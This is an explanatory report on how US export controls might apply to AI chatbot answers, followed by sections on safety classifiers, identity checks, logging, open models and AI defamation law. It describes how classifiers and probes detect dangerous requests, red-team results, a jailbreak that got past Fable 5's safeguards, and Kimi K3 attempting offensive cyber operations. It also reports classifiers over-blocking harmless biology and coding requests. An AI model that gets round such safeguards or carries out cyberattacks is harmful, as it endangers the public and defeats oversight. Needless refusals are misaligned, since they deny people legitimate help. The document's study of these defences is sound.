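ITAR instead has a closed list of channels through which information can enter the public domain. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) counts information as public domain if people can get it through channels such as bookshops, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patent offices or open conferences in the United States. University research qualifies if the researchers ordinarily publish their results. Any other form of public release qualifies only after a government agency has approved it.

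The list does not mention the internet. Export Law Blog reports that the State Department once refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain for this reason, and objects that the list does include libraries. But the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* tells its researchers that websites without access controls do count. So military information that a model repeats from an open web page may not be in the "public domain" as ITAR defines it, even though anyone can read it.

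### One answer, five readers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to refit the rear hatch of an invented armoured truck, and the model replies: "Tighten the hatch bolts to 85 newton metres." Assume that the truck is on the Munitions List and that its maker prints this figure only in a confidential repair manual. The figure is then technical data. The provider sends the answer from the United States to five people:

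| Reader | Is the answer an export? | Does the provider need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in an Ohio office | No | No |
| Brazilian citizen on a work visa in the same office | Yes, a deemed export | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Brazilian citizen with US permanent residence, in the same office | No, permanent residents count as US persons | No |
| Brazilian citizen in São Paulo | Yes | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
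| The US citizen from Ohio, on a business trip to São Paulo | Yes | Perhaps not, as an exemption may cover it |

The answer for the US citizen in Ohio is "no" because the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* excludes transfers of technical data between a person in the United States and a US person there. According to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, the EAR's deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents either.

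Boston College explains that an ITAR release counts as an export to every country whose citizenship the reader holds or has held. If the Brazilian on the work visa used to be a Venezuelan citizen, the answer is also an export to Venezuela.

If the truck's maker starts selling the repair manual in bookshops, none of the five answers needs a licence any more, even though their wording is the same.

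### Information that a model produces

The agencies wrote these rules for people who send documents to each other, but a working schematic is as dangerous from a chatbot as from a leaked file. The fullest argument that the rules also apply to chatbots is *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article by the Law Reform Institute, a US legal policy group that includes former State Department lawyers. The article starts from the rules' definitions, which depend on what the information is for and do not mention who or what produced it.

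This argument is convincing when the answer is correct. But models also invent plausible figures, and it is hard to describe a wrong figure as "required" to build or repair anything. If the model had given the engineer in São Paulo an incorrect torque of 8.5 newton metres, the provider would have exported very little technical data. An agency could reply that a design with a few mistakes may still save an engineer months of work. Accuracy therefore matters to the legal question, but judging it requires knowing the subject well or testing the result.

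### Recombined public facts

Providers' best defence is that their models learned mostly from public text. They can argue that if every fact in an answer is in a library, the answer is public too, however the facts are arranged. A student who combines three library books in an essay has not created a military secret. The Institute itself accepts that the exemptions exist because controlling widely available information would be futile.

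But a model can also derive information that none of its sources contains, and on this point the Institute's argument is stronger. The EAR exempt technology that "has been made available to the public", which does not cover a conclusion that nobody has published.

Many answers fall between rearranged public information and a discovery. Suppose public data sheets give the size and grade of the truck's hatch bolts. Any mechanic could look up a suitable torque in a standard table, which is close to the commonly taught engineering that ITAR excludes. But if the right torque depended on an unusual alloy and would take a specialist six months to work out, it would be new information in any ordinary sense. The effort needed to derive the answer from public sources seems a sensible dividing line, and courts use something like it for trade secrets. But neither definition mentions effort, so a provider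 cannot rely on that test.

An answer based on unpublished files raises no such dispute. If a defence contractor's internal assistant retrieves the truck's confidential manual and summarises the repair for a foreign employee, the summary discloses technical data even if the model adds no information of its own.

### Private answers

The Institute does not consider a chatbot a kind of public library, because each answer goes to one person and both exemptions require distribution to the public at large. A provider might argue that the comparison holds because anyone can ask the same question. However, a library book exists before a reader asks for it, while a model may produce an answer only once, in response to one unusual prompt.

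Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explained that the EAR, which govern dual-use technology, do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". On that reasoning, a provider could, oddly, need a licence to give an answer to one foreign engineer but not to post the same answer on an open website. ITAR mostly avoids this problem, because putting technical data online does not clearly make it public domain unless the government has approved the release.

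ITAR also regulates a second category, "defense services", which could cover a chatbot's help even when every fact it gives is public. A company needs approval to provide these services, which include helping foreign persons to design, repair or use military items. ITAR's definition of technical data excludes public-domain information, but its text does not repeat that exclusion for defense services. A model that helps a foreign engineer find a fault in a military radar might therefore provide a defense service even if it uses only public information.

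The Institute warns that future models could act as "an on-demand technical consultant" for an adversary, but it bases its legal argument on technical data rather than defense services. That is probably the safer argument, because "furnishing of assistance" suggests that the provider knows what they are helping with. If that knowledge were not needed, the publisher of an engineering textbook could be providing defense services to every foreign reader.

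### Who is the exporter?

Liability falls on the exporter, so establishing it requires identifying who that is. As the Institute quotes them, the EAR describe a person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". ITAR uses the word "exporter" without defining it. The foreign user cannot be the exporter because that user is the recipient, and the Institute concludes that the exporter must be the company that developed the model and runs the service.

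An agency looking for an exporter would probably accept that that company has control, because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards the model has, and it is the only party that can stop the answer. The company may object that it controls very little, unlike an engineer who emails a drawing abroad. The user chooses the question and can lie about where they are, and nobody at the company reads the answer before it goes out.

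Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) are more cautious. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, they write that if a public model releases controlled biological information to foreign citizens, this "could be" a deemed export for which the developer or deployer is responsible. Two of the three work at the Institute, so their paper is not independent support.

The conclusion also applies only to closed models run by their developers. If one company builds a product on another's model, both have some control over the answers. If a user in São Paulo downloads an open model and runs it at home, the answer never crosses a border, and it is hard to see who could have exported it. The Institute excludes open models from its argument.

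### Liability without fault

According to the Institute, civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness. A provider could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering. But criminal penalties require a wilful violation under both export control statutes.

Strict liability is harsh when the exporter cannot find out in advance what it is exporting. A manufacturer that is unsure about a product can ask the State Department whether it belongs on the Munitions List. The department consults the Defense and Commerce departments and gives a preliminary response within 10 working days of a complete request. If there is no final decision after 45 days, the manufacturer may ask for faster processing. A chatbot provider has only a few seconds to respond to a user, and it cannot request a review before the answer has been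 generated.

The government would also struggle to find violations. SIPRI points out that transfers of software and technology are much less visible to the authorities than transfers of goods, so proving a violation takes special methods such as audits with digital forensics. A chat leaves little evidence outside the provider's own records. An agency that did learn of a violation could decide not to punish a provider that had taken reasonable care, but the provider could not count on that.

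### Free speech

Requiring a licence for information also raises a constitutional problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a language model, as their own speech rather than the model's. A rule that makes someone get permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which US courts treat with suspicion.

This problem arose under ITAR in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written. A federal district court agreed that his software was speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher stress that it is not a binding precedent.

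They expect courts to be more tolerant of an administrative licensing scheme than of a direct ban on publishing research, provided the scheme has procedural safeguards. ITAR is a poor example of such safeguards. The State Department's text calls licensing decisions "highly discretionary" and excludes them from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

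Still, the free-speech argument is weakest for users abroad, where the licence requirement matters most. These users generally cannot invoke the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it. US citizens at home do not need a licence to receive an answer. The argument is stronger for foreign people living in the United States, who can invoke the First Amendment, and for providers, if a court accepts that a model's answers are partly their own speech.

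### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Institute also tested whether models give out this kind of information. It asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of item on the Munitions List. The questions were straightforward and used no tricks to get round the models' safeguards. The Institute assessed the answers with help from an ITAR specialist who used to analyse for the State Department whether items fell under the regulations. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

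The test shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. The Institute calls it a proof of concept, and its published account omits the number of questions and how often the models produced controlled information. The Institute keeps the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide, which is sensible but prevents others from repeating the test. Nobody built the items to check that the answers were right, so some of the information may have been useless. The word "likely" also matters, because only the government can officially determine whether information is controlled, and it has not ruled on these answers.

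The result may understate what current models can do. Models have become much more capable since the 2025 article, and a determined user would try more than plain questions.

### Foreign experts inside AI companies

Deemed exports can happen inside an AI company before it releases a model. Developers ask specialists to check whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons, and many of those specialists are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that if a model reveals controlled information during such a test, showing the answer to a British colleague in California may be an export to the United Kingdom.

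Licensing requirements differ greatly between the EAR and the ITAR. For certain biological technology, the EAR require no licence for members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but these do not cover controlled information about biological agents. A first authorisation under either system can take a month or more, and companies often want to finish testing within weeks. They can wait, run a worse test without foreign experts, or risk a violation.

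In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about this "regulatory roadblock" and asked for general authorisations to let companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without separate licences. Bloomfield and colleagues want a narrower exception, limited to approved organisations and to experts from low-risk countries, with records the government can inspect. Their version would be easier to defend, because a general authorisation would rely more on each company's judgement about whom to trust.

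### The rules in December 2026

When the Institute published its argument, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. The Commerce Department's latest major rule on AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not provide it. The rule, in force since 19 November, mainly covers who may use advanced chips, including remotely.

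A company now needs a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide significant computing power to businesses headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One engineer in Shanghai asking a chatbot about radar uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. The rule also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

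The same November rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have set up worldwide licensing of advanced chips and controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. Its repeal removes the separate export category for model weights. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a June 2026 order required a licence to export two Anthropic models to any foreign person. Neither that order nor the November rule settles when a particular answer is an export.

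Many other governments are also unsure how their controls apply to AI models and training data, according to SIPRI, which recommends that they publish their interpretation of terms such as "required". Many also have catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items destined for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in some countries under a UN arms embargo. Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control* says that British law may require a licence for an AI system if the exporter knows or suspects that its outputs could support weapons of mass destruction. A user's messages could give a provider that suspicion, even if the model's answers contained nothing on any control list.

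## How well do classifiers and identity checks protect controlled information?

Classifiers are good at recognising dangerous subjects such as nuclear weapons, but they cannot determine whether a particular answer is legally controlled, because that also depends on who receives it and whether the information is already public. Identity checks can supply some facts about the recipient, though operators of public chatbots rarely know their users' nationality. Organisations that run an AI system for their own staff have an advantage because they can label their own documents and know who their employees are.

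### How a topic classifier works

A topic classifier estimates how likely each request or answer is to belong to a forbidden category, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. To build one, developers write rules for what the category includes and excludes, have a language model generate examples of both kinds, and train a smaller model to tell them apart.

The most detailed public account is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Anthropic system that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older version checked requests and answers separately, while the new one reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This helps with technical data, because an answer such as "85 newton metres" can't be assessed without the question, which might be about the rear hatch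 of an armoured truck.

The system works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing. For each token $t$, it calculates

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

where $a_t$ is the list of the model's internal numbers at that token, and training sets $w$ and $b$. The system averages $z$ over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger a block, and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has done most of the work.

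If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results. In a month-long trial on live traffic that began in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the language model. The full system flagged about one in 110 of those queries.

### Thresholds and safety margins

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a false alarm does damage $F$, a miss does damage $M$, and the score $p$ is the true probability that a request is harmful. Allowing the request costs $pM$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)F$, so the system should block it when

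$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Of the requests just above that threshold, 999 in 1,000 are harmless.

A classifier's scores are rarely true probabilities, so developers set the threshold by testing. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

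Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin as a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. The margin makes the system less likely to miss a harmful request that looks innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), because a minor jailbreak usually unlocks only requests inside the margin.

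Anthropic gave Fable 5, released in June 2026, a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The margin has since shrunk. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop comes from a rule change rather than a more accurate classifier, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not.

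When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but it would not be safe for controlled technical data, because giving a foreign reader a controlled figure is an export even if the weaker model does it.

### Tests on nuclear, biological and chemical topics

Anthropic developed its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year testing Anthropic's models, then drew up a list of warning signs with a low enough secrecy level to share with the company. Neither side could use real data to test the classifier, because the agency had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' privacy, so Anthropic generated test prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop.

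Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic gives its overall accuracy as 96.2%. Together, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, so if there were 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false alarm rate of 3% would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts, so the perfect score doesn't rule out a rate that high.

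In real use, the classifier raised false alarms during a period of news about the Middle East, flagging some conversations that were only about current events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

The evidence is stronger for the broader system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It flagged 0.05% of live queries, and because almost all live queries are harmless, its false alarm rate could not have been much higher than that. But the rate may be higher for scientists. When the researchers tested the probe alone, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

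Misses are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful requests went unnoticed. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack the system. The testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. At the older system's rate of 13 per 695,000 attempts, they would have found about four, so some of the improvement may be luck. On a separate set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the best version of the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed.

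The latest published figures for biology cover only false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users can now ask about symptoms or laboratory results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement does not include a miss rate. Without one, readers cannot tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient threshold.

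### Dangerous topics and controlled information

Topic classifiers and export law do not always restrict the same information. A textbook explanation of how a nuclear chain reaction works covers a dangerous subject, but anyone may publish it. The torque for an armoured truck's hatch bolts sounds harmless, but sending it to a foreign engineer may require a licence if the figure appears only in the maker's confidential repair manual.

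A developer could train a classifier on the categories of the US Munitions List instead of on dangerous topics. The classifier would then probably detect that the question about the hatch concerns a military vehicle, but its score would still not depend on who the reader was or whether the maker had published the manual.

The developer could add a search of public sources for the same facts. Finding the torque in a published book would be good evidence that the answer is lawful. Finding it on an open website would be weaker evidence, because the military rules do not clearly treat the internet as a public source. If the search found nothing, the figure might still be in a library book that nobody has scanned. A classifier is therefore more useful for choosing which answers to check further than for making the final decision.

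### A model that assigns export classifications

Models may eventually help with the legal classification too. Each item on the US list of dual-use goods has an Export Control Classification Number, made up of a digit for the general category, a letter for the type of product and three more digits. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a small 2026 trial in which Claude Opus 4.8 assigned these numbers. The model received a few example questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations.

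The examples were promising. The model combined the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations, converted units correctly and recognised an Nvidia AI accelerator board from a picture alone. It also identified a controlled chip-making machine from its name, even though the researcher had mistyped the model number. But in one case the model used a hint in the question, which included exactly the measurements needed to apply the relevant rule. In real applications, those details are buried in data sheets and letters.

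IAPS did not calculate an error rate, and a handful of questions would have been too few to produce a useful one. It argues that the acceptable number of errors is zero, because a wrong classification can send a controlled item abroad without a licence, and checking the model's answer takes an official as much work as classifying the item from scratch. IAPS concludes that a model must be at least as reliable as a human licensing officer. That standard is more realistic than zero errors, since officers presumably make mistakes too.

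The trial covered items that somebody had already described for classification, but a chatbot's answer may contain only one fact about an unnamed part. Even a correct classification number would not settle whether the provider needs a licence. IAPS recommends a pilot programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security to test the model on realistic documents.

### The order of June 2026

Checking nationality became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two models it had released on 9 June. They were versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. After the release, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

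On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

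The Commerce Department uses "is-informed" letters like this one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. No earlier letter had been as broad as this one, which covered every foreign national in the world.

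Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the dual-use regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

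The second ground is a weak justification for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement.

Lawyers also disputed whether using a model over the internet is an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the Bureau did not already have it.

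Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights or source code, and that the Bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay answers convincingly that an engineer can also, with effort, recover source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes that version.

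The essay also discusses a theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who, like the Law Reform Institute, raises the possibility that an answer is itself controlled technology. This theory fits ordinary chatbot answers better, and it avoids the dispute about remote access because the user plainly receives the answer. But the Commerce Department did not rely on it. In its letter, the department treated the models themselves as the controlled items and did not name any item that their answers could help someone build.

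On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes his second letter, which exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day.

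Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

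The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and users can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A provider therefore also needs to notice repeated attempts and stop them.

This episode is weak evidence about how well a classifier would protect controlled technical data. The government was worried about the ability to find and exploit software flaws, not about a particular blueprint or manual on a control list. A classifier can recognise a request to attack software from the conversation, but it can't recognise an unpublished torque value that way because nothing in the number shows that it came from a confidential manual.

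No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The government could therefore send a similar letter to another developer with no court ruling against the first order.

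### Checking location and nationality

A provider can estimate a user's location from the internet address of their device and block whole countries. This is cheap, but users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer elsewhere. Location blocking also cannot detect a deemed export, because the foreign reader is inside the United States. Checking passports can identify foreign citizens, but a passport does not show which of them are US permanent residents.

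The hatch-bolt torque shows how each check would treat different readers, assuming that it appears only in the confidential manual:

| Reader | Licence needed? | Location check | Passport check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Allows | Allows |
| Brazilian citizen on a work visa in Ohio | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Wrongly allows | Blocks |
| Brazilian citizen with US permanent residence, in Ohio | No | Allows | Wrongly blocks |
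| Brazilian citizen in São Paulo | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Blocks | Blocks |
| US citizen visiting São Paulo | Perhaps not | Blocks | Allows |

A system that knew each reader's location, citizenship and residence status would get the first four right. Somebody would still have to check whether an exemption applies to the traveller. One passport also does not show a reader's other or former citizenships, which count under the military rules.

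Providers have begun to collect some of this information. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June order to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* describes the identity checks Anthropic requires for certain uses and says some users may leave because of them. Asking for a passport only when a classifier flags a conversation would spare most users, but someone with an ordinary question about truck repair might be flagged and have to show one to get an answer.

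Verifying an account does not prove who is typing, because colleagues share logins and thieves steal them. Anthropic says that companies copying its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts at once. Identity checks make this more expensive, but a determined foreign government can probably find people with genuine US documents.

### Trusted users

A provider can restrict its most sensitive abilities to people and organisations it has vetted, instead of checking everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. The scientists' programme grew out of a partnership with the US government. OpenAI said it planned a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, with advanced cybersecurity work open first to a group of testers and later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

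These lists help with requests that no classifier can judge by wording alone. A vaccine researcher and somebody building a weapon can use the same words to ask to examine a dangerous virus, but vetting gives the provider evidence about the user's purpose. OpenAI also uses information about users to tighten restrictions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that Astra's training lets the model apply a stricter standard for refusing requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

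However, a trustworthy user may still not be allowed to receive controlled data. A respected US laboratory may employ scientists from a dozen countries, and releasing technical data to one of them can require a licence even if the provider has vetted the laboratory. Lutnick's letter of 26 June dealt with this by expressly exempting the foreign employees of the organisations on his list. A private company cannot grant that exemption through its own list of trusted users. To be useful for export control, the company's list would have to record which licences cover each person and which data those licences cover.

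### Technology control plans

Defence contractors and universities already use technology control plans to protect controlled information. These written plans identify the controlled data an organisation holds, name the people who may see it, and set rules for matters such as locked rooms, computer accounts, staff training and records. An organisation can extend its plan to its AI assistant by using the same permission checks that protect trade secrets during retrieval.

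Suppose the truck's maker lets only authorised employees search its confidential manual. A US engineer who asks about the hatch gets the correct torque, while a foreign colleague without a licence gets an answer based on public documents. The company classified the manual beforehand, so nobody has to guess the legal status of a finished answer.

The plan can fail if someone forgets to label a document, or if an authorised engineer pastes the assistant's summary into a shared folder that everybody can read. The summary should therefore carry the same restrictions as the manual. If an outside company hosts the assistant, the company's foreign technicians may also be able to read the questions and answers.

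The company also has to be careful about how it uses nationality. US law generally prohibits employers from discriminating by citizenship when they hire, and export rules do not give them a general right to exclude foreigners. A plan should restrict access to particular data. This takes more work than keeping foreign staff away from the assistant, but it lets them use the assistant for everything else.

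### Logging

Logs help a provider discover an export and find related attempts, though they cannot undo it. Anthropic required customers who used Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. It still requires this by default for Mythos models. Its newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data on the customer's infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. This is better for a defence contractor, which may not be allowed to leave technical data on another company's servers.

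Monitoring can also reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single answer. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The provider can close such accounts, but the users keep any answers they have already received.

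Export law generally requires exporters to keep records for five years, so if an answer is an export, the provider may have to keep a record of it long after the thirty-day monitoring period ends. The log is also another copy of the controlled data. A foreign employee who reads it to investigate a possible violation may cause another violation, so the provider has to restrict who can review it.

### Models that anyone can download

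Providers' classifiers, identity checks and logs work only when a model runs on systems the provider controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it without those safeguards. The model's own training may still make it refuse some requests, but such refusals have not been reliable. *Sovereign by necessity* describes a joint British and American government assessment in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

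Removing hazardous material before training is harder for users to reverse, because there is no filter to switch off. But a model that understands software well may still work out some attacks it hasn't read about.

Removing controlled information from the training data may work better for an unpublished fact than for a general skill. A model that wasn't trained on a truck's manual cannot reproduce the bolt torque it specifies, although it might calculate a similar figure from the size and grade of the bolts. But the developer first has to recognise the manual in the training data.

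## When is a false AI statement defamation?

A false AI statement can be defamation under US law if it damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company, at least one other person receives it, and the provider was at fault. Fault is often the hardest to prove because nobody at the provider reads an answer before it goes out. OpenAI won a Georgia case in 2025 after both sides had gathered evidence. In 2026, Google failed to end two similar suits at an early stage. A German court ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishers without asking whether Google was at fault.

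### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between US states, but a claimant generally has to prove that the speaker communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the speaker was at fault, and that the statement harmed them. An AI answer can complicate each of these elements.

Whether an answer makes a factual assertion depends partly on the question. Henderson and colleagues compare several requests about a man called Brian Lee. If a user asks what crimes Lee has committed, an answer that he robbed someone is a factual assertion. If the user asks for a story about a robber called Brian Lee, the same sentence is fiction. A request for "factual support" for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night is harder to classify, because the user may want either real evidence or an invention.

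The statement must also be about the claimant. Many people are called Brian Lee, and a model may combine facts about several of them. If its output describes Brian Lee as a robber, an innocent man of that name has a claim only if readers would take the output to be about him.

A false statement can be defamatory even if only one person other than its subject reads it, so a statement in a private chat can qualify. But someone who finds a false accusation by asking a chatbot about themselves cannot sue over that answer alone, because nobody else received it. They have to show that the chatbot gave the accusation to someone else, and usually only the provider has records of other users' chats.

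Since a model is not a legal person, Henderson and colleagues expect courts to treat the company that runs it as the speaker. The company could object that the user caused the answer by asking for it, since courts in some copyright cases have treated the user of automatic software as the one who acts. But Henderson and colleagues think courts will probably count designing a system to answer questions as the company's own act. A user who passes the answer on also publishes it. A separate question is whether AI answers are covered by Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

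Harm is hard to show if the only reader was sceptical. Some states presume harm from certain very serious accusations, but Tennessee does not. Even so, evidence of humiliation or emotional distress can be enough to show harm there without financial loss, as Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

### Whether a warning defeats belief

Most chatbots display a notice that answers may be wrong. Providers argue that a reasonable reader who sees such a notice does not take an answer as fact.

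Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written extensively about AI and libel, rejects this argument. *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt from his work published on The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that a warning cannot serve as a contractual waiver because the person accused of a crime has not agreed to anything, even though the user may have accepted the risk of error. Volokh also argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. This seems right, since an employer who reads that an applicant "may" have stolen from his last job might well hire someone else.

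Henderson and colleagues think a warning protects the company only if it makes the user understand that the answer is untrue. Many users ignore warnings as boilerplate, and even lawyers have submitted invented cases from ChatGPT to a court. OpenAI's own app-store listing promised "Instant Answers", which suggests that the answers are correct. Warnings also become less convincing as models improve, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to expect one. A warning can also increase the user's own risk, because someone who reads it and then repeats an accusation has been told that the accusation may be false.

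The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* sets out what Volokh considers perhaps the strongest argument for protecting AI companies. On this view, an answer is a valuable first step in research, which the user can then check. The argument is persuasive when the user is a journalist who will verify a story before publishing it, but much less so when the user is a landlord who rejects a tenant without checking.

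### Negligence and actual malice

The fault a claimant must prove depends on who they are. A private person normally has to prove at least negligence, which means the speaker should have known the statement was false. Politicians, celebrities and other public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not require ill will.

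A plaintiff must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, which only requires that a claim be more likely true than not. On matters of public concern, even a private person must prove actual malice to get punitive damages or compensation without proof of harm.

A company has no mind of its own, so US courts ask what the people responsible for the publication knew. At a newspaper, those people are usually a reporter and an editor, but nobody at an AI company chose the words its system produced. Adams explains that claimants can use circumstantial evidence, such as an invented story, a motive to harm the claimant, or a refusal to admit a known error.

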